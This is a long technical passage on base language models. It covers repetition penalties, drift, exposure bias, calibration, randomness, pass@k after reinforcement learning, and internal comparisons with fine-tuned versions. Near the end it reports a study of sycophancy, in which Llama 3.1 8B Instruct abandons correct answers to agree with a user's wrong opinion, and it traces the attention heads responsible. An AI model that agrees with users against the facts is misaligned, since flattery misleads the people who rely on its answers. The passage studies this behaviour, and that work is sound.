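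Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, compared the DRY penalty with other penalties on three assistants. They counted how often the chosen token extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens. This happened at 12.4% of steps without a penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. Random changes to the logits at the same rate as DRY's had almost no effect, so DRY's reduction in repetition came from its sequence matching. DRY didn't lower Llama 3 70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

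Chen and Wang later found two weaknesses in DRY, the first in text with many line breaks, colons or quotation marks. The penalty grows with the length of the repeated match, and a match can't cross these marks, so the penalty stays small when only a few tokens separate them. In their outputs, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between two such marks. Transcripts and few-shot prompts for base models have this structure, so DRY may be weakest on them.

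The second weakness is that DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and another mathematics test by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. This contradicts the result for Llama 3 70B, though the two teams used different models. Each team also had a method to promote, since Weidmann invented DRY, while Chen and Wang proposed a replacement. Chen and Wang's version counts how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, including line breaks and punctuation. Its penalty triples with each further occurrence after the second.

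| Settings | Loops that ran to the length limit, out of 1,800 structured outputs | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 319 | Baseline |
| With DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| With DRY and the count | 0 | About the same as with DRY |
| With the count alone | 1 | About the same as the baseline |

The count alone looks better for reasoning, but it still interferes when a user asks for exact copying. Nobody outside the team appears to have tested it yet.

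### Changing the tokens where a loop begins

Another approach is to change the text where the loop starts. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues had a Llama model write 1,000 continuations. In each one that degenerated, they replaced the first two tokens of the first loop with alternatives from the model's two most probable choices, then let the model continue. The share of degenerate outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

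The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding would have repeated the loop exactly on a second attempt from the same point, whereas sampling might have avoided it anyway. A large share of loops therefore depends on a narrow choice between two plausible tokens. Lee and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the chance of a long loop. They raised the highest chance of staying in the loop for another step to the power of the number of steps, then multiplied the result by the chance of entering the loop. A small change in the chance of leaving therefore makes a big difference over many steps. If the chance of staying is 99% at each step, 61% of loops are still running after 50 steps, compared with 8% if it is 95%.

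A program can detect a loop only after it has started, but if the completion interface reports token probabilities, the user can delete the text from the first repeat onwards, add the second most probable token and continue from there. This is the least intrusive remedy for someone studying a base model, because it leaves the model and the rest of the text unchanged. The user should still record the change, because the output is no longer an ordinary sample. Users may need this remedy more often with compressed models. When Lee and colleagues removed parts of a network to make it smaller and then fine-tuned it, degenerate outputs rose to between 12% and 15% with sampling and to about 63% with greedy decoding.

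Developers can also train a model to avoid the tokens that begin loops. Lazaridis and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5 4B, using pairs of better and worse tokens from the points where loops had started. One detector found loops in 181 of 400 outputs before training and in none afterwards. But 113 of the 181 prompts that had produced loops still led to outputs that ran to the length limit. When the researchers instead edited a few parts of the larger Gemma 4 models, endless self-correction often replaced exact loops. One model kept returning to the title of a television episode it couldn't recall, and wrote that it was looping.

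## Finding out why the text has changed subject or register

Besides repeating itself, a continuation can drift, changing subject, register or quality when the prompt did not call for it. For example, GPT-2's passage about stranded whales turned into one about seabirds. Drift has four main causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The prompt fits several kinds of document | One unusual word or line, after which the text keeps to a new style |
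| Real documents of this kind change style partway through | Comments, an advert or a page footer after the article, often still on its subject |
| One document has ended and another has begun | A clean break, then text that reads like an opening and has no link to what came before |
| The model's own errors have become part of its prompt | No single break, but text that gets odder or less accurate over hundreds of tokens |

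### When the prompt leaves the source open

Suppose a prompt describes a small town, and its wording makes the text an encyclopedia article with probability 0.95 and a forum post with probability 0.05. A certain slang word has a probability of 0.0001 of coming next in the article and 0.01 in the forum post. (All these numbers are invented.) By the sum over sources, the model gives the slang word a probability of

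0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 1 in 1,700. If the program happens to draw it, Bayes' rule gives

P(forum post | slang word) = 0.0005 / 0.000595 = 0.84

The opening fitted both an encyclopedia article and a forum post. The slang word, a single token, raised the probability of a forum post from 5% to 84%, so the text will probably continue as one. To a reader, it looks as if an encyclopedia article has changed register.

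In the other 99.94% of cases, the program draws some other token and the forum reading slips from 5% to 4.95%. The rare large rise and the common small fall cancel out:

0.000595 × 0.84 + 0.999405 × 0.0495 = 0.05

The same is true for continuations of any length, because summing P(continuation) × P(forum post | continuation) over all continuations gives P(forum post). So if the program samples from an ideal predictor's probabilities unchanged, the predictor becomes more certain of the source as the text grows, but no source becomes more likely on average. If P(forum post) is 5% at the start, about 50 of 1,000 long continuations will be forum posts.

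A reader who labels each text by its most likely source will recognize those 50 gradually, because nothing distinguishes them at first. The share should then level off at 5%. If it climbs to 20%, an open prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Changing the sampler changes how often continuations resemble each possible source. Suppose the text has a 5% probability of being a forum post, and a certain word has a 1% chance at each position in a forum post but never appears in the more common source. A typical top-p setting would remove such a rare word at every step. Each position without the word is weak evidence against a forum post, and after 100 tokens the probability of a forum post falls from 5% to 1.9%. Since truncation keeps the word out of every continuation, the continuations as a whole shift towards the more common source. A high temperature makes rare words more frequent and has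 the opposite effect.

### Near-empty prompts

The extreme case is a prompt that gives almost no evidence about its source. Kwon and Zou wrote 36 such prompts, including "Actually," and "This article presents,", for *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026). They ran sixteen models on the prompts without a chat template, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and collected 16,000 outputs from each model. A program based on one of the sixteen models labelled the topics.

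| Family | Models tested | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Also typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 reasoning | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | Competition-style programming problems |
| Qwen | 5 instruct, 2 reasoning | 22.7% | 2.6% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 1 instruct, 1 hybrid | 19.9% | 4.6% | Bible quotations |
| Llama | 5 instruct | The lowest share | 1.9% | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) |

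All sixteen models had been through post-training, so none is a base model. Kwon and Zou describe the outputs as reflecting the distribution each model acquired in training, which is fair, but the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Removing the template doesn't undo post-training, as the coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" also appear in more than a quarter of the repetition loops from Qwen and GPT-OSS.

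Even these prompts influenced the subject of the text. Expository openings led to more medicine and biology, and prompts made only of punctuation led to more mathematics and programming. Phrases like "This article presents" are common in research abstracts, so the increase in medicine and biology is what one would expect if a few words can change the likely source.

For base models, the closest evidence comes from Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They used the base versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models with public training text, to generate text from an empty string. They then found the training passage most similar to each output and divided its similarity score by the typical score for human writing outside the training set. Text generated from an empty string was closer to the training data than text that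 continued 1,000 tokens of a human document. This is expected, because an empty prompt doesn't tie the model to one unfamiliar document.

The similarity mostly fell as the passages grew from 50 to 500 tokens, which Davydov and colleagues take as evidence that the models do more than reproduce their training data. But they varied the length of the passages they compared, not the position in the text, so the result doesn't show that a text becomes less similar to the training data as it goes on. They also point out that nonsense would count as novel.

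### Changes that real documents make

Web pages often contain text besides the article, such as an advert in the middle, a list of related stories, a comment section or a footer, and a model trained on such pages learns to predict all of it. GPT-2's "Scroll down for video" is one example. One of the Llama loops that Kwon and Zou print repeats an invitation to follow a page on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, the kind of line that closes a blog post.

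The earlier calculation doesn't rule out this kind of change, because a news page with comments is a single source with two registers. A better model would make the same change more convincingly. The change usually comes at the end of a paragraph, after a familiar line such as "3 comments", and the new text often stays on the subject because commenters discuss the article. After an advert, the article may resume.

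To tell whether the model changes register too often, the user needs to compare its continuations with real pages. If 40% of real pages of this kind have reached the comments by the 800th token, about 40% of the continuations should have too. The right figure depends on how thoroughly the developer stripped menus and comments from the training pages, so it will differ between models.

### When one document ends and another begins

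Developers train models on sequences of a fixed length, but documents vary in length. Developers usually join documents end to end with an end-of-text token between them, then cut the result into equal pieces, a method called packing. One training sequence may therefore contain the last half of a recipe followed by a court ruling. Some developers prevent the network from using text before the boundary to predict text after it, while others leave it to learn that the earlier document is irrelevant.

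The user sees a second document only if the software doesn't stop at the end-of-text token. The model then starts again as if from an empty prompt, and unrelated text follows the recipe.

The model must also have learned to produce the end marker. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics of the Unwritten*, tested a Chinese GPT-2 pretrained without end markers. When asked to complete school essays, it always ran on to the length limit. After fine-tuning on 1,615 essays that ended with a marker, it ended 76% of its essays by itself. Adding a separate marker at the end of each paragraph raised this to 93%, and human judges liked the endings better.

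The English GPT-2 learned to predict an end token in pretraining, but apparently only in certain positions. Bai and colleagues found that the token's perplexity at the true end of a story was 103 when it directly followed the last paragraph and 26,479 when a line break came first. Fine-tuning reduced the first figure to about 4, but the second only to about 20,500. A stray line break after the last sentence could therefore keep GPT-2 from ending the document and make it continue with something else. Newer models may not have this problem, which is easy to test for by comparing the end token's probability with and without the line break.

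### Errors that become part of the context

Suppose the model in the earlier example slightly overestimates the slang word, giving it a probability of 0.002 at each step when the correct value is about 0.0006 or less. The error hardly matters for any one token, but over 100 tokens it raises the chance of at least one slang word from 4% to 18%. Once the word appears, a forum post becomes the more likely source. The model therefore produces more forum posts than the prompt justifies, and the excess grows with the length of the text.

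The network always predicts from real text during training, but during generation it predicts from text it has partly written itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call the possible harm from this mismatch exposure bias.

Measuring entropy is one way to look for the cause. A model's entropy at some position is the average of −log P for the tokens it samples there, so it measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. For an ideal predictor, average entropy matches the average loss on real text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, tested four models and found that the two didn't match in any of them. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text, but the equivalent figure for its own long generations was 61.2. The smallest rise, in a Transformer trained on news text, was from 28.1 to 34.7. Comment sections and footers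 can't explain such gaps, because real text contains them too.

They also proved a limit on how large the gap can become:

gap in entropy ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

ε is the model's average error per token, T is the length of the text and M is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy can't exceed log M, so the limit adds no information once the square root reaches 1. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this happens at an average error of about 0.0005. A very low prediction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that long texts will turn out well, though the result doesn't predict that they will go wrong.

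Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as human text went on, while the entropy kept rising in text the models generated themselves.

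Larger models did little better on prose. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times as large still has 74% of the gap. On code, the exponent was about −0.35, so the larger model has 45% of the gap. Llama 2 and Pythia barely improved with size on prose.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are to blame. They consider a toy model that derails whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such a token changes with the number of training tokens m as

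m^(1/α − 1)

In ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because a larger collection keeps bringing in new rare words. For the code, they measured α = 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to what they observed. They note that three datasets are few for such a claim. They also speculate that newer models improve faster because of mid-training on cleaner, less varied text, but most of the developers haven't published enough detail to check this.

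These base models, from 2024, seem to be the most recent ones measured this way. Anyone with the hardware could make the same measurement on Prelude 9B, and comparing its checkpoints from before and after annealing would test the guess about mid-training.

Lowering the temperature closes the gap but makes the text less varied. About the same temperature closed it for small and large models. Cao and colleagues proved that, in principle, a method can close the gap without reducing variety. It would lower the probability of each token that leads to uncertain text later on, but it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it is unusable as it stands.

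### The dispute over exposure bias

Rising entropy shows that generated text departs from real text. It is harder to establish whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model's own text harms its later predictions. If it does, replacing that text with real text should help. The researchers trained a Transformer on Wikipedia, gave it prefixes of 20 to 60 words and scored the words it wrote next. BLEU scores were almost exactly the same after real prefixes as after prefixes the model had written, with ratios between 0.998 and 1.003 that did not grow with prefix length. Scores were 6% to 10% higher after real prefixes than after prefixes with their words shuffled, so the test could detect damage. Even after shuffled words, the model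 soon returned to readable sentences, which the paper calls self-recovery.

That BLEU score compares the output with Wikipedia text in general. A fluent passage on the wrong subject would score well, so BLEU could miss the drift a user cares about. A stricter measure, based on the probabilities of the next word given the prefix, showed a loss of 1% or 2%.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured how errors accumulate in generated text, using a method from research on robots that learn by copying an expert. If a learner makes an average error of ε per step on the expert's path, its total error over T steps lies between Tε, when mistakes don't affect later steps, and T²ε, when each mistake spoils everything after it. They had the smallest GPT-2 write up to 512 tokens and used a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert. Total error grew faster than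 linearly with length, and they describe the growth as near-quadratic.

This describes the shape of the curve more than its size. With full sampling, the model made 39% more errors than it would have without accumulation. In the worst case, it would have made several hundred times as many. Errors rose by 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search.

The lowest excess, 25%, came at a temperature of 1.2, which Arora and colleagues say produced the most coherent text. Their printed sample casts doubt on this, since it starts from a passage about a man trying to run the Union blockade of Savannah and goes on to General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish". The expert is also a language model of the same kind, so it may be unreliable on strange text.

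The two findings are compatible, because a model can write a sound next sentence after 60 of its own words and still move steadily away from the subject over 500. In their results, perplexity tracked the average error per step almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9997, but tracked the accumulated error per token much less closely, at 0.40. A good perplexity score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles long texts well.

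*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the common assumption that errors compound independently, which the earlier example of a 2% error rate per token relied on. A Transformer predicts each token from all the text so far and can recover from a small error. The paper cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, so an early mistake may leave most tokens far after it unaffected. This is consistent with self-recovery and suggests that drift comes mainly from errors in the few tokens that set the subject, such as a name or a date.

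### Facts that get worse along the way

Accuracy can decline while the style stays perfect. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had the base model Llama 2 70B write encyclopedia-style biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts, about 44 on average, and marked them correct or wrong. The researchers then looked for the point that best separates correct facts from wrong ones:

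drift score = the highest value, over all split points, of ½ × (share correct before the split + share wrong after it)

If only the first three and the fifth of ten facts are correct, the best split comes after the third fact and the score is ½ × (1 + 6/7) = 0.93. The biographies averaged 0.78. Because the score uses the most favourable split, even facts in random order would usually score above 0.5. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those of shuffled facts, and found clear drift in a little over 40% of the biographies.

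The decline often started early, with the split falling within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of the biographies. Longer texts didn't have higher drift scores. Smaller Llama 2 models made more mistakes but had nearly the same drift scores.

Exposure bias is not the only possible cause of this decline, because biographies also start with the easiest facts. A person's nationality and profession appear on many pages, while their school may appear on only one. Even if a model's earlier errors had no effect on what it wrote next, it would still produce correct facts first and wrong ones later, as in the lists that ran from correct items to invented ones. Giving the model a true first half of a biography and checking the second half it writes would show how much of the decline comes from earlier errors.

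### A procedure for finding the cause

1. Display the special tokens. If an end-of-text token stands just before the change, the document had ended and the software should have stopped there.
2. Run the prompt again at a temperature of 1 with no truncation and no penalties. If the texts no longer move in one direction, the settings caused the drift.
3. Go back to just before the change and generate about 50 continuations. If few of them change in the same way, one chance token was responsible. If most do, the cause lies earlier, so move the restart point back until the change becomes rare. The passage between the last two restart points contains the cause.
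4. Generate several hundred continuations from the original prompt and label each one at 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens. A share of forum posts that levels off points to an open prompt. If it keeps growing, compare it with real documents at the same positions, because they may change register too. With 400 samples, a true share of 5% will usually come out between 3% and 7%.
5. Replace the model's text with real text of the same length from a similar document, and let the model continue from there. If the quality recovers, the model's own text was doing the harm.

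If an interface reports token probabilities, you can also average −log P of the chosen tokens at each position over many samples and plot it against the model's loss on real text. A growing gap between the two matches what Cao and colleagues found. This check works only with unaltered sampling.

### Keeping the text on course

The user can fix an open prompt by adding context. Suppose the user adds a title and a first sentence that are 20 times as probable in an encyclopedia as on a forum. The odds that the text is an encyclopedia article rise from 19 to 1 to 380 to 1. If the slang word then appears, the probability that the text is a forum post rises only to 21%, so the text will probably remain an article. In a long text, the user can also repeat some of this evidence along the way, for example with section headings.

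When a document has ended, or its article has ended and comments have begun, the user can cut the text there. If the model doesn't produce the end-of-text token, stop sequences such as "Related articles" or "Comments" can help end the output.

For declining accuracy, Spataru and colleagues compared several ways of stopping early or choosing between alternatives.

| Method | Facts per biography | Correct | Correct facts kept |
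|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44 | 45% | All |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10 | 82% | 42% |
| Stop once the end token is among the five most probable | 14 | 58% | 43% |
| Write each sentence several times and keep the most consistent version | 40 | 53% | Not reported |
| The same, but stop when the versions begin to disagree | 23 | 64% | 68% |

In practice, nobody can stop a text exactly where it starts to drift, because finding that point requires knowing which facts are correct. Using the end token to decide when to stop takes little computation but discards more than half of the correct facts. Comparing several versions of each sentence keeps more of them but takes roughly 40 times the computation for a full-length text. Looking up answers with a separate question-answering system once per text didn't help.

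If one token caused the change, the user can restart generation just before it. Restarting where the change becomes visible may be too late, because an earlier odd word would stay in the prompt and keep making the new source likely.

Loom, a program that Janus built for writing with GPT-3, makes such restarts routine. It displays the text as a tree, in which the user can generate several continuations from any point, follow the best one and return to earlier branches. Suppose 30% of continuations drift within 100 tokens, independently of one another. A text of 1,000 tokens then has about a 3% chance of staying on its subject. If the user generates four continuations every 100 tokens and picks one that hasn't drifted whenever there is one, the chance rises to about 92%.

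The resulting text is partly the user's work, since each choice of branch adds information that the model didn't supply. Anyone who publishes it as an example of base model writing should report how many branches they discarded, as OpenAI reported how many tries each GPT-2 sample took.

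## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

To find out what post-training changed, a researcher can give the same tasks to a base model and its fine-tuned version. But the two models respond differently to the same text, so a gap in their scores may come from the prompt, the scoring or the sampler, even if both have the same knowledge.

### Making the comparison fair

The base model and its fine-tuned version should differ only by the training under study. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's own assistant, and the other three came from stages of an open recipe called Tulu 3. Because all four share one base, the researchers could also see which changes went with which kind of post-training.

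Choosing the test format is harder because it affects how much a base model appears to know. In an invented example, a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:" and the correct option is A. A base model gives A a probability of 0.04, D 0.02, and B and C 0.01 each. The other 0.92 goes to line breaks, blanks to fill in and further questions. If the test counts written answers, the model is right 4% of the time and appears not to know the answer. If the test compares only the four letters, the model is marked correct because A has half of their combined probability. Adding a few solved questions at the start of the prompt would move most of the 0.92 onto the letters, without giving any information about this question.

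Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, evaluated OLMo 1B over the course of pretraining. They put four worked examples in the prompt because models without post-training tend to do poorly without examples. For classification tasks, they picked the label whose first token had the highest logit, which gave better results than restricting the model's output. Fine-tuned models were also sensitive to prompt format, and did worst when the prompt contained only raw inputs and outputs, with no description of the task.

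Scoring by letter has the opposite fault. It gives credit for an answer the model would rarely write, and it can underrate an assistant that often begins with "The correct answer is". Reporting both scores is best.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as giving two models the same prompt. The table shows three approaches. One is from West and Potts, and the other two are from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

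| Study | What the two models received | What could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Identical text, in the format used to train the fine-tuned model | The base model may lose points for handling the format badly |
| West and Potts | Each model's own format, with some instructions reworded for the base model | The wording may cause part of the difference |
| Chen and colleagues | The same wording, with a chat template for the assistant only | The template may cause part of the difference |

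None of these is right for every purpose. Running both models in both formats, where possible, shows how much of the gap between them depends on the format.

Taking more samples also makes the comparison more precise. If two models each do something about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points with 100 samples from each, and about 4 points with 1,000 from each.

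### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. Researchers usually sort the answers into bins by probability and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average probability in b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number. If a model gives every answer a probability of 90% and gets 75% of them right, the error is 0.15.

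The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions, calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities less accurate because it has a different objective from next-token training. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, one of two answers is 70% likely to be right, and the model gives that answer with probability p. The next-token loss is lowest when p matches the real frequency, 0.7. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. This pushes the model towards always giving the likelier answer, and p then no longer measures how likely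 that answer is to be right. Developers often limit this push by adding a penalty for moving far from the base model.

GPT-4's calibration figures cover one model and one kind of question, and post-training has changed a great deal since 2023. They are a reason to measure calibration in a newer base model and its fine-tuned version, but a poor substitute for that measurement, which requires only token probabilities and a few thousand questions with known answers.

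### Variety and randomness

A more recent test of a similar property uses random numbers, for which the correct probabilities are known exactly. West and Potts asked each version of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. Every number should come up 9.1% of the time. The base models' most common answer was 7, as it often is with people, but only by a modest margin. The post-trained models favoured 7 much more strongly, and their distance from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times that of the base models or more. Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time. Every 70-billion-parameter version was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

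For the smaller models, West and Potts raised the temperature of each post-trained version until its next token was at least as uncertain as the base model's. Its numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the added uncertainty went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models were asked for ten numbers at once, the totals for each number became more even, and some of the larger post-trained models came closer to uniform than the base model. But they did so by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten such numbers contains about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained version most often produced none. Measuring only how often each number appeared would have missed this difference.

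West and Potts then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to the model's most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
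| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, trained on demonstrations only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model wasn't good at rock-paper-scissors. Its most likely move typically had a probability of about 50%, when it should have been 33%. The post-trained models were worse, and became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

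In both games, the version trained only on demonstrations stayed closest to the base model. This fits the calculation about p, because training on demonstrations still minimizes next-token loss, while later training stages reward preferred or correct responses. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the stages also used different data.

West and Potts tested creative writing with four-line poems on everyday topics. In each of four contests, people compared five poems from the base model with five from each of two assistants. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four. It never won on pleasantness. It won only once on preference, and its typical poem ranked near the bottom on that measure. Its winning poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". All five poems about sleep from Meta's assistant begin with "Softly".

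The contests were small, and all the models came from one family. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). Developers who train on what raters prefer may therefore get more pleasant poems but fewer unusual ones. A base model may suit someone who wants many different drafts and is willing to throw most of them away.

### Many attempts at the same problem

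Variety is also useful when a program can check answers, because only one attempt has to succeed. Yue and colleagues used this to study what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds to reasoning. In this kind of training, a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they took n samples for each problem, where n is at least k, and counted the number of correct ones, c:

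pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 0.5.

The following invented example shows how two models can change places as k grows.

| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
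|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

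| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.5 | 96.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 74.4 | 97.2 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 450 training steps | 76.3 | 95.4 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The fine-tuned model scores much higher than the base model on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, their scores are close, though after 150 training steps the fine-tuned model is still slightly ahead on MATH500. The clearest sign of a loss is on Omni-MATH, where longer training kept raising the single-attempt score and lowering the 256-attempt score. In another comparison, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its fine-tuned version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

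Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved in AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest for high-school students. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and does not give it new ones. When they raised the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy, the gap between the two models narrowed only slightly.

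Both models received the prompt used in training, and Yue and colleagues note that base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses to it. Some of the increase from 34.5% to 74.4% may therefore come from learning to handle the format. If so, the base model's result with many attempts is more impressive, but its first-attempt score understates how well it could do with a better prompt.

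Guessing is a more serious problem for large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model solved six that they could judge clearly, and for five of those, at least one of its solutions was valid.

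However, one of the base model's solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. The model uses a valid formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so it still gets the right answer, 73. One example doesn't overturn the paper's result, but it shows that the result depends on what a reader accepts as valid reasoning.

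The experiments on code and on problems that include images started from models that had already received some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare a true base model with its fine-tuned version. In the coding results that are listed by problem, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had not.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, which usually means a planned progression from easier problems to harder ones. To show this, researchers would need problems that the trained model solves reliably and the base model doesn't solve even with a good prompt and many attempts. Even then, if the base model fails a problem in all of 1,024 attempts, this shows only that its chance of success on each attempt is probably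 below 0.3%. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and suggested that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, clearly extended what a model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Imitating a better model can therefore add abilities, even if rewarding a model's own successes mostly makes them more frequent.

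### A change in preferences

Post-training also changes predictions where no answer is more correct than another. In the earlier coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each side a probability near 50%.

The design avoids most of the problems with format because both models continue the same text. Marks and colleagues took five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had preferred in an earlier evaluation and five that it had avoided. They paired each preferred task with each avoided one and wrote every pair twice, swapping which task went with "heads", for a total of 50 prompts. The swap cancels out any general tendency to write "heads". They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1.

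The 50 prompts reuse the same ten tasks, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated prompts. The disliked task in the printed example, about poisoning a city's water, is also harmful. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to steer any text away from such content, as it did with the list of instructions for making anthrax. A test with two harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would distinguish a preference between tasks from avoidance of harm.

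### What base models already contain

Comparing the internals of a base model and its fine-tuned version can show whether post-training created a new mechanism or adjusted an existing one. Refusal is an example of an adjusted mechanism, since base models already refuse some requests. The assistant persona may be another.

Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lu and colleagues examined a direction in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads text. They call this direction the Assistant Axis. The assistant persona lies at one extreme of the axis, close to helpful, professional human characters. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from this extreme, the models seemed to lose their identity as AI assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the activations the same way without any intervention. The same axis exists in the corresponding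 base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

This suggests that post-training moved the model to one end of a scale it had already learned from human text. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may be biased, because studies will find mostly patterns left over from pretraining if those are easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong opinion, allows a more precise comparison. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct factual questions with four options, then repeated them with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the opinion. To find the parts of the network responsible, they ran the model on the prompt with the opinion, but replaced the output of one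 component with its output from the prompt without it. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_replaced − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

where D is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. An effect of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the original preference, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A few heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on the plain questions almost unchanged.

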